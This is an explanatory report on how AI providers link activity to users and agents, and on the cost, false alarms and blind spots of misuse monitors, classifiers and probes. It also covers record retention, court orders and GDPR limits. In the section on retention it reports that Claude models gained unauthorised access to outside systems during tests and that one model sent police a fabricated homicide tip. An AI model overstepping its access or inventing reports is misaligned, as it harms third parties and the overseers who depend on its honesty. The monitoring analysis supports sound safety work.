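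Both companies ask developers to hash personal details. A hash function turns an email address into a fixed-length string. The same address always produces the same string, and you can't practically calculate the address from the string. But someone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Phone numbers are even easier to recover this way, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds.

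A shop can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash. If two shops hash the same email address in the same standard way without a key, the provider can tell that the strings match without knowing whose they are. If each shop uses its own key, the strings differ and the provider can't link them. Secret keys therefore improve privacy but make it harder to detect a campaign that runs through several applications.

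### Payment details, devices and identity documents

An end-user ID shows only that the developer attributes some requests to the same user. OpenAI advises developers to link each user's account to an existing account, such as Gmail, to make it harder to sign up under a false identity. It says requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

Payment and device details help link accounts, but they don't reliably identify a person. One company card may pay for a hundred employees, and a family may share a laptop. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that IP addresses can change and that different people can share one. In the shop example, the provider doesn't receive the customer's IP address, because the requests come from the shop's server. These signals are more useful in combination, as in Anthropic's investigation of the distillation campaigns.

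Providers sometimes ask for stronger evidence of identity. In April 2026 Anthropic began verifying the identity of Claude users for a few purposes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) reports that users need a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Persona, an identity-checking company, keeps the images for Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't accept digital or temporary paper IDs, so some people may be unable to prove a genuine identity.

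Anthropic also added identity checks to its appeals process from 8 July. They apply to a small group of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). These users may have to give up a pseudonym to contest a mistake.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes how OpenAI protects its trusted-access programme for security researchers. At enrolment, Persona checks a government ID, and OpenAI also considers signals such as device health. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which is much harder to steal than a password. Those who don't lose the extra access but can keep using ChatGPT. The ID check connects a person to the account, and the passkey makes it more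 likely that the same person is still using it.

Anthropic's user profiles can extend verification to people who reach Claude through another company. *User Profiles* describes a link that the company can send to a customer, who can use it to enrol in a programme. The profile then records whether Anthropic has granted the customer a particular kind of trust, such as trust for cyber work. A security firm could therefore get wider access for a verified tester without extending it to everyone whose requests use its API key.

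### Trace fields for conversations and agents

Within its own systems, the shop has to connect the records of several programs. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, records each step of a job, such as a call to a tool, as a span. A trace contains all the spans of one job. But if each message from a customer starts a new trace, a support conversation with six customer messages produces six separate traces.

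OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields that can connect the six traces. `gen_ai.conversation.id` identifies the conversation, `gen_ai.agent.id` identifies the agent, and other fields record the agent's name and version. If every program in the shop fills in the same conversation ID, a monitor can collect the traces, including the subagent's work, and put them in order. The agent ID then shows which agent took each step.

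Software has to supply these IDs only when they are available. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* leaves adding a conversation ID to developers who manage the conversation history themselves. In an April 2026 version of the conventions, the fields still had the status "Development", which means they may change. Honeycomb, whose product displays such traces, requires a conversation ID on every span.

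The AI software for Drupal, an open-source web system, recorded agents and subagents with custom tags, so every tool that displayed them had to rebuild the grouping. The Drupal proposal *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* reports that one update introduced a new tag that no existing tool could read, and it recommends using OpenTelemetry's conversation field instead.

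These fields make records easier to join, but they don't prove who did what. The program that performs a step also writes its ID, so a faulty or hijacked program can write the wrong one. The traces also stay with the shop unless it sends them elsewhere.

### IDs for agents

Chan and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, usually one chat session or agent run. The ID would contain identifiers for the system and the instance, along with attributes such as past incidents. It would also link to the IDs of the agent that created the instance and any agents the instance created.

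In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent starts several subagents, perhaps at different AI companies, and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each subagent's ID with its call record. Investigators can follow the links from these IDs back to the first agent and, with the AI company's help, to the user. Without the IDs, they could ask internet providers to trace IP addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that the IDs could save time in this case.

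The telephone company also needs to know that the ID is genuine. A digital signature can show who issued the ID and that nobody has altered it since. An attacker could still attach a genuine ID to a different agent, so the ID also has to be bound to the agent's output. Chan and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on weak IDs could accuse innocent users. They recommend limited trials of IDs, mainly where agents handle large payments or contact people, and would still let agents without an ID use services.

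In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues add identity binding, which means verifying a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which other drivers can read but can't trace to the owner without the registry. A trusted intermediary could similarly hold the names behind agents and release them only under set conditions.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that an ordinary cryptographic key shows that a program holds the key, but not who runs the program or whether someone has changed its code. The paper presents a prototype that combines a biometric check of the operator, identity records on a blockchain and a cryptographic proof of which program ran. This would give much stronger evidence of identity than an API key, but it would be a lot for a shop to set up just to answer questions about parcels.

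### Delegation, and what companies have adopted

Standards bodies have mostly tried to adapt existing methods of identifying software. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that an agent can't be recognised by its behaviour, because the same prompt may lead to different actions each time. The usual solution is to treat the agent as a running program and issue it a signed identity document, as companies already do for other software. Some newer credentials name both the agent and the person or organisation it works for.

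When an agent acts for someone else, it matters that the log names both the agent and that person. If a shop's agent uses an employee's login, the delivery company's log shows the employee cancelling 300 parcels at three in the morning. With a delegated credential, the log can show that the agent cancelled them on the employee's behalf. A monitor could then file the event under the agent's history and still notify the employee.

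The US standards agency NIST began a project on agent identity in February 2026. Its draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed linking agents to specific users and recording each agent's actions under that agent's own identity. The draft covered agents inside companies and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It drew more than 600 responses.

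In October NIST published ten principles for companies and consumers in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a log of its actions that the agent can't alter. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it has yet to publish its practical guide.

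The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools, already authorises access with OAuth, an established standard. OAuth tokens help one service decide what an agent may do, but Chan and colleagues point out that they can't link an agent's activity across services or connect subagents to their parent. Developers can also send end-user IDs to OpenAI and Anthropic, although neither company requires them for ordinary use. A monitor therefore can't assume that an ID will stay attached to a task from the first agent to the last tool.

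### Joining two people and splitting one

A monitor that uses an identity key can mistakenly combine different people's activity in one history or split one person's activity across several.

Suppose three employees share a login, and each triggers one false alarm with a score of 0.5 on the same day. The login's total reaches 1.5, above the threshold of 1.2, so all three may lose access, although each contributed only 0.5. If one person instead triggers three real alarms with the same score, each under a different ID, each ID's total stays at 0.5 and the provider does nothing.

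Shared accounts are the most obvious reason different users' histories get joined, but software can join them too. On one of its interfaces, Vercel's gateway truncates end-user IDs longer than 64 characters. If a developer's IDs are longer than that and differ only at the end, several customers could end up with the same ID.

Joining histories can do harm even when nobody loses an account. If two members of a family share a ChatGPT account, a safety note about one person's suicidal thoughts could affect the answers the other receives. The second person might also learn something the first wanted to keep private.

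When someone steals an account's credentials, their requests are added to the owner's history. The thief may benefit from the owner's years of ordinary use or trusted access, and the owner may later be blamed for the thief's requests. OpenAI tells developers to revoke an exposed API key promptly, and NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. Revoking the key stops the thief, but to correct the history, the provider also has to estimate when the theft happened and remove later flags from the owner's record.

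Splitting often has innocent causes. If a shop uses email addresses as IDs, a customer who changes address gets a new hash. OpenAI doesn't carry identifiers between its APIs, so a developer who sends one with text requests but omits it from image requests leaves the image requests unlinked. Using an internal customer number for every service avoids both problems. Splitting can also let a banned user return, as when the attacker in Tumbler Ridge used a second ChatGPT account.

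A provider can reduce the harm from both errors by matching its response to the strength of the link. A shared payment card might justify a closer look at both accounts, but it should take more evidence than that to count one account's violations towards a ban on the other. If an end-user ID may represent a whole office, the provider could block individual requests and ask the developer which person sent them before it blocks the ID.

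### Names, pseudonyms and anonymity

Supporters of strong identity argue that a history has little value if anyone can start a new one. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming computer-generated music from many fake accounts. If each account had required a verified person, he would have needed many willing people. Verified identity also gives victims someone to hold responsible, and lets a provider offer a dangerous capability to a known researcher without offering it to everyone.

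The same paper gives reasons to keep some anonymity. Reducing it could discourage whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas, and a leak could expose users to harassment. Stored identity documents are also a new target for thieves. Vineet Kumar, the founder of the CyberPeace Foundation, warns in NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data* that government IDs and biometric data concentrate sensitive information in one place.

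A monitor can often work with a pseudonym instead of a real name. For example, it can detect that someone has asked for parts of the same exploit on five days if the pseudonym stays the same throughout. A real name becomes useful when the provider wants to contact the police or keep a banned person from returning. This favours pseudonyms for ordinary use and identity checks for the most sensitive capabilities, which is roughly how OpenAI treats cyber work.

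Privacy-preserving credentials could make pseudonyms harder to multiply. Chan and colleagues mention the option of revealing only that a real person is responsible for an agent. In one possible design, an issuer checks a person's documents once and certifies a secret number s, which stays on the person's device. For each service, the device computes a pseudonym:

p = H(s, service)

H is a hash function. The device also gives the service a zero-knowledge proof that p comes from a certified secret. The proof doesn't reveal the secret or the person's name. If a person opens two accounts at OpenAI, both have the same p, so OpenAI can join their histories. Anthropic would receive a different p, so the two companies couldn't combine their records by comparing pseudonyms.

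This would prevent much of the splitting within one provider, but it wouldn't show whether the right person is holding the device. People could still lend their credentials, a risk that Chan and colleagues also raise for agent IDs. If the issuer certifies a new secret for anyone who reports a lost device, a banned person can get a new pseudonym. If it always restores the old secret, it has to keep a way of recovering it, and a mistaken ban follows the person to every new device.

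## Cost, delay and false alarms at scale

Once a provider has decided whose history a session belongs to, it has to store that history and consult it millions of times a day. A hypothetical service might handle 10 million agent sessions a day, each with 100 messages and about 200 KB of text. If one session in 100,000 is harmful, the service has 100 harmful sessions a day.

### Storing and reading the history

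| Record | Size per session | Per day | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 200 KB | 2 TB | 60 TB |
| One embedding (1,024 numbers) | 4 KB | 40 GB | 1.2 TB |
| Score, date and account number | 50 bytes | 0.5 GB | 15 GB |

Storing 60 TB of transcripts costs about $1,200 a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, which is trivial for a service of this size. Embeddings save space only if the monitor makes few of them. Embedding all 100 messages in a session separately takes 400 KB, twice as much as the text.

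Reading the transcripts costs far more than storing them. A session of 200 KB contains roughly 50,000 tokens, so reading every session once takes 500 billion tokens a day, or $500,000 at an assumed $1 per million tokens. A monitor that judges each message together with everything before it reads much more. Pramod and colleagues point out that its reading grows with the square of the number of messages. With 100 messages of 500 tokens each, it reads:

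500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,525,000 tokens

That is about 50 times the length of the transcript, and it raises the daily bill to about $25 million. A provider can lower the bill by judging only the agent's messages and by reusing computation for unchanged text. But a monitor that reasons in writing before each score produces ten to a hundred times as much text.

### A cheap check on everything, a costly one on little

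Few providers would spend millions of dollars a day to look for 100 sessions, so they check traffic in stages. A cheap check covers everything and passes a small share to a more expensive model. *StepShield* (2026) starts with fixed text rules that cost practically nothing to run. These rules were enough for 74.2% of agent steps, and a language model judged the rest at $0.0003 a step. If each message in the illustration counts as a step, the language model would cost $300,000 a day without the rules and about $77,000 with them.

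The first stage also limits recall, because the second checks only what the first flags. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful sessions it receives, the two together catch 81%. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured the trade-off between token use and recall in a monitor that sends an action to a language model only if the action triggers a gate. The gate cut token use by 69%, but recall fell from 81.5% to 72.8%. The false-positive rate also fell, from 11.8% to 5.9%, though this is a difference of only four false alarms in 68 harmless runs.

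Ten of the harmful runs were caught only by the full audit. In five of these, the gated monitor examined the relevant actions, but its verdicts were too mild or too few to add up to an alarm. Skipping steps can therefore lower a running score even when the monitor reads the most important ones.

Claude Code's auto mode uses the same model for both stages. The first stage outputs yes or no as a single token and errs towards blocking. On its own, it would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of dangerous ones, according to Anthropic. The second stage reasons in writing, but only about actions the first has flagged. It cuts the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the first's computation on the input.

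### Probes in production

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for conversations that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and its refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute the system needs.

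A classifier that read each answer together with its prompt was more robust than the older system but used 50% more compute. A later design put a model about a third of the size in front of a newer version of this classifier, and the small model escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The small model accounted for 77% of the total compute because it ran on all traffic.

Anthropic therefore replaced the small model with a linear probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of numbers the main model has already computed. In an example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe smooths its scores with a moving average:

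s_t = α · z_t + (1 − α) · s_(t−1)

Here z_t is the raw score for the latest token, and α sets how quickly the average changes. The probe needs to store only one number, s, between tokens. If the score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test attacks |
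|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Answer read with its prompt | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small model first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The refusal rate in the last row comes from a trial in which the system ran in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of this traffic. If the rebuilt older system added as much to the model's running cost as the original did, the new system would add less than 1%. The evidence that the new system is also more secure is weaker, because the last figure is based on a single serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

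Google also uses probes in production to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. Their combined system uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent about 8% of cases to Flash, it had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Such a combination can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap.

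| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 20.9% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 26.3% |

The probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash. Harmful intent emerges gradually in these conversations, and memory is supposed to help in such cases. The miss rate also depends on how the probe combines its scores. A probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while the selected probe, which averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, missed 3%.

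Both companies tested single exchanges or conversations, not account histories, but their results show that a provider can afford to score all its traffic. An account monitor could then store those scores at almost no extra cost.

### False alarms among 10 million sessions

In simulated traffic, the cross-account monitor by Brown and colleagues caught 65.8% of campaigns and flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations. If both rates applied to single sessions in the illustration, the monitor would flag about 147,000 harmless sessions and 66 harmful ones a day, so about one flag in 2,200 would be correct.

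If each flag takes five minutes to review and each reviewer spends six hours a day on flags, the provider needs about 2,000 reviewers. Together, they would spend about 186 hours for every harmful session they found.

The monitor looks much better on the simulated traffic because that traffic contained one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones. At that ratio, the same two rates would make about 31% of flags correct. Pramod and colleagues therefore advise against judging a monitor by its precision on a benchmark, where harmful cases are far more common than in real traffic.

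Review capacity should arguably determine the acceptable false-positive rate. With 100 reviewers, the provider could handle 7,200 flags a day, so it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.07%, and recall would probably drop below 65.8%. Some researchers assume that people can review 2% of an agent's runs, which would mean 200,000 sessions a day for this provider.

### Testing the same users again and again

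A false-positive rate of 0.1% per session sounds low, but a user with ten sessions a day reaches 1,000 sessions in about three months. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm by then is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

False alarms tend to recur for the same users because people often do the same kind of work every day. In Google's test, Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts and 14.1% of harmless security questions. A security tester might therefore trigger a false alarm with about one question in seven, while a travel writer might never trigger one.

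In an extreme case, all the false alarms would fall on 1% of users, with 10% of their sessions flagged. The average false-alarm rate would still be 0.1%. After 1,000 sessions per user, only 1% of users would have had any false alarms, and those users would have had about 100 each.

A monitor with memory may treat 100 flags as 100 separate pieces of evidence when they all come from the same misunderstanding. Counting similar flags only once would help but would also hide some real repetition. Alternatively, once a reviewer has cleared a certain kind of work, the monitor could give less weight to similar flags on that account.

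### Blocking at once or reviewing later

A monitor that blocks has to finish its check before the agent can continue. If a check takes two seconds and runs on all 100 messages in a session, it adds more than three minutes. If it runs on only 5.5% of them, it adds 11 seconds on average. A review after the session causes no delay and can use the whole record, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

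False alarms matter less if the automatic response is mild. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue, so a mistaken block typically leads to only one retry. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a blocked action. In the illustration, the same rate would mean a million such sessions a day, far too many for people to review.

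OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes another mild response. If a request to Codex looks like risky cyber work, OpenAI may send it to the older model GPT-5.2. Someone doing legitimate security work can keep working, though perhaps with worse results.

### Letting old evidence expire

Expiry, like a short half-life, limits how many false alarms can build up on one account. Suppose the provider restricts an account after three flags, and a harmless user has ten sessions a day, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. In a given 30-day period, the user has about a 0.4% chance of three or more false alarms. If flags never expire, the chance rises to about 71% after a year.

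Deleting old clusters keeps a cross-account monitor fast. If the monitor opens 10,000 new clusters a day and deletes each after 30 days, it never has to compare a request with more than 300,000 clusters. Without deletion, it would have 3.65 million clusters after a year, and each request would need about twelve times as many comparisons.

If scores decay over time, the provider can delete an entry once its score is too small to matter. A score of 0.5 with a seven-day half-life drops below 0.01 after 40 days.

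### One account, many agents at once

An account's record can also go wrong when many agents work at the same time. Suppose an account has a suspicion total of 1.0 and runs 50 agents, each on a different server. Every server reads the total before any other server has updated it, adds 0.1 for its own agent and writes back 1.1. The total should be 6.0, but the record shows 1.1, so a provider that restricts accounts at 1.2 would not restrict this one.

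The provider can avoid this error by storing each event separately and calculating the total from the events. It can also send all of an account's events through one server, which updates the total in order but may make the agents wait.

It is harder to establish what several agents were doing at the same moment. Biswas, in *Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents* (2025), explains that there may be no single program with a view of the whole job, that messages between agents take time, and that new agents can join partway through. Biswas proposes that each agent keep a timestamped log. To reconstruct the job at a given time, the monitor starts with the first agent's log and follows its calls to other agents, allowing for small differences between their clocks.

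Such a snapshot can show whether agents A, B and C have all finished, but not reliably what A was doing when B reached a particular step. A misuse monitor may need that information, for example to tell whether one agent had already copied a customer database when another connected to an outside server.

### What providers disclose about alerts and review

Providers publish more about the outcomes of their monitoring than about the alerts behind them. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for the first half of the year, or about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each ban for five minutes would take about 875 people. Software therefore probably makes many of these decisions, although a person can also ban thousands of linked accounts with one decision.

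Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same period, about 2,200 a day, and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from 3% in late 2025. The company doesn't publish the number of alerts or reviewers alongside these figures.

OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic" but gives no figure. In the illustration, even 0.1% of traffic would be 10,000 sessions a day.

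The EU's Digital Services Act requires periodic reports on automated tools and human moderation resources, according to OpenAI's 2025 report. Anthropic's reports under the act cover only certain features of Claude.ai, so they contain little information about the monitoring of agents that use its API.

The companies give more detail about child safety. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the US clearing house, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Anthropic made 15,079 reports, about 84% of which came from hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Hash-matching takes little computing power and is rarely wrong, but it works only for files that someone has already identified, and a new campaign by agents has no known fingerprint to match.

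### Cheaper models and human attention

If the price of a token drops by 90%, the cost of reading all 10 million sessions once falls from $500,000 to $50,000 a day. But if the provider keeps using the same model in the same way, it still gets 147,000 false alarms.

It could spend the savings on a stronger model that rereads every flagged session. If this model dismisses 99% of the harmless sessions and keeps 90% of the harmful ones, about 1,530 sessions remain, of which 59 are harmful. About 21 reviewers could handle this load. Even at the original price of $1 per million tokens, the rereading costs about $7,400 a day, so automation can make human review practical.

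Adding a third model would help less if it made the same mistakes as the first two. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less with each other than two separate classifiers did, and worked better together. Different kinds of monitor may therefore be more useful together than several similar ones.

A better model doesn't necessarily reduce both missed misbehaviour and false alarms. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer cases of misbehaviour than some weaker models but raised moderately more false alarms. Lower prices encourage people to run more agents. If traffic grows tenfold and the false-positive rate stays the same, reviewers get ten times as many false alarms.

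People make mistakes too. In Anthropic's comparison with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few complete cases than to a stream of small alerts, although these users are in the middle of their own work and are not trained reviewers.

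Automation is easier to justify for blocking a command, which usually leads only to a retry, than for banning a user or reporting them to the police. O'Leary calls police referrals complex, and about a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly debated what to do about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. If ten of the 59 harmful cases each took a dozen people an hour, they would take 120 staff hours a day, nearly as much as the first review of all 1,530.

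## How long to keep records, and what privacy law allows

People can review a case, hear an appeal or correct a mistake only while the record exists. Keeping records longer gives them more time, but it also leaves more private material for someone to steal, reuse or demand in court.

### Problems found months later

Some misuse happens slowly, and a monitor can connect only the steps still on record. A decaying account score keeps some information after the text is deleted, but it reflects only what the monitor already found suspicious, and investigators often need material that nobody flagged. In the earlier example of the bookkeeping agent, the firm discovered the fraud after six weeks, when records kept for 30 days would already have been deleted.

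On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began to review transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others in which the model also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the missing set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, it would no longer have had the transcript of this incident.

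The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic also took more than two months to discover that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), in an automated test, the model had instructions to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. One page had a police tip form and no description of a suspect, but the model wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description"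 near the street named on the page.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

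Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other actions the company identified in its tests and its own use of Claude. AFP describes the source as an internal review, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic expects to disclose more cases as it scans more transcripts. Anthropic therefore probably found the tip by searching stored transcripts later, rather than through an alarm when the model sent it.

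A 30-day limit would have deleted the transcript by 17 August, six weeks before the discovery. Keeping it longer only made the late discovery possible, whereas a check that stopped the model before it submitted the form would have prevented the tip to the police. Anthropic has since built such controls, and they blocked every reported case in the company's tests. The result is modest because those cases had prompted the work, but Anthropic could run the tests only because it had kept the evidence.

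All these transcripts came from Anthropic's tests and internal work. As far as Anthropic knows, none of the cases in the October report involved customer data. The transcripts are therefore a strong reason for a developer to keep its own test transcripts for a year or more, but a weaker reason to keep customers' conversations that long.

### What a long record exposes

If traffic is steady, the number of sessions on record is proportional to how long they are kept. The illustrative service with 10 million sessions a day holds 300 million sessions if it keeps them for 30 days and 7.3 billion if it keeps them for two years. A thief who copies the whole store gets about 24 times as many sessions with two-year retention.

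Keeping records longer also gives a company more time to find new uses for them. A company could use conversations kept for security to train a model, or an employer could use them to decide whom to promote. Some new uses are close to the original purpose. For example, Anthropic may use flagged conversations to improve its safety systems even if the user has opted out of model training, according to Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*.

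Courts can demand any records a company has kept, and can also order it not to delete them. In May 2025, in the copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve chats, including those that users had deleted. The publishers wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and argued that people who used it to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation.

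OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand in June. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, and the general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September.

In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing names and other identifying details. The publishers had earlier asked for 120 million. OpenAI had itself proposed a sample of 20 million, but then wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% were irrelevant. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The court considered that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the limits on who could read the material were sufficient protection.

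The sampled conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so they had probably survived because OpenAI keeps saved chats until users delete them. De-identification also has limits because, as Tom's Guide points out, a conversation about a diagnosis or a dispute at work can contain personal information even without the user's name.

A short retention period protects users from legal demands for their text only if the company deletes the text before a court orders it to stop deleting. A lawsuit can therefore suspend a company's promise to delete text after 30 days.

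### What four companies keep

The table covers consumer chatbots except where it mentions an API. Entries marked 2025 come from that year's policies, which may have changed since. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Record | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default (2025) | 18 months by default (2025) |
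| Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | – |
| Chats outside the saved history | Usually 30 days | Usually 30 days | Up to 72 hours | – |
| API records for misuse monitoring | 30 days for Mythos-class models | Up to 30 days | 55 days (2025) | Up to 30 days (2025) |
| Flagged content | Up to 2 years | Longer than the usual 30 days if necessary | – | – |
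| Safety scores | Up to 7 years if the session is flagged | Up to 30 days for the API, or longer if necessary | – | – |
| Chats reviewed by people | – | – | Up to 3 years | – |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* confirms that when automated systems flag a session as violating the usage policy, the company keeps the content for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. An earlier version applied the seven-year period for safety scores to all Anthropic products and did not limit it to flagged sessions. The current page also lets the company keep chats for as long as it needs to combat violations, so two years is not a firm limit.

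OpenAI's exception for its API logs, which can include safety scores, is also open-ended. Google's longest retention period applies to chats that people have reviewed. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before reviewers see them, and deleting a chat doesn't delete the reviewed copy. Microsoft also has people review some Copilot conversations, and users can't opt out completely.

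### Limits under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, which includes most prompts and any suspicion score attached to a person's account. A company has to justify its own retention period under several rules, because the GDPR doesn't set a specific number of days.

| Article | Rule | What it means for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
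| 5(1)(b), purpose limitation | Collect data for a stated purpose and don't reuse it for an incompatible one | A provider can't freely turn misuse logs into advertising profiles |
| 5(1)(c), minimisation | Use only the data the purpose requires | If a score is enough, the provider shouldn't keep the transcript |
| 5(1)(e), storage limitation | Keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires | The chance that old logs might be useful one day isn't enough |
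| 6(1)(f), legitimate interests | Allows necessary processing unless the person's interests outweigh the company's | This is the usual legal basis for security monitoring |
| 17, erasure | People can have data deleted in certain cases | A banned user can ask, but the provider may have grounds to refuse |
| 22, automated decisions | Restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Some automatic bans may need human review |

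Legitimate interest requires a three-step test, in which the provider identifies an interest, shows that it needs the data to pursue it, and weighs that need against the effect on the people concerned. The GDPR's introductory recitals recognise fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, so a provider that monitors for misuse can easily meet the first step. The second step is harder because the provider has to show that a shorter record would not be enough.

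A provider could test whether keeping records longer helps by running the same monitor on records cut to 7, 30 and 90 days. If the monitor caught many more confirmed campaigns with 90 days of records than with 30, the provider would have a good argument for keeping the extra 60 days. If it caught only one or two more, the provider would have to weigh them against storing three times as many conversations. Different harms may justify different periods, since an espionage campaign can last for months and a burst of spam is usually over in a day.

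Processing health information or other sensitive categories of data requires one of the exceptions in Article 9, in addition to a legal basis such as legitimate interest. OpenAI's safety summaries about suicide would probably count as health data. A monitor that keeps whole transcripts will collect such data by accident, which is another reason to delete the text early.

Even if a user asks for erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, the company can keep data that it still needs for a lawful purpose, has a legal duty to store, or needs for legal claims. If the user objects to processing based on legitimate interest, the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Preventing a dangerous user from returning could be such a reason, but it would rarely justify keeping all of that person's harmless chats.

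The legal-duty exception covers duties under EU law or the law of an EU member state, so an American preservation order doesn't qualify by itself. A company subject to both EU privacy law and such an order needs another basis for keeping the data, such as a legitimate interest in complying with the court.

### Bans and scores under Article 22

Article 22 applies if software alone makes a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing one answer would rarely have such an effect, but cutting a freelancer off from a tool they need for work might. The company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person explain their side, contest the decision and get a human to step in.

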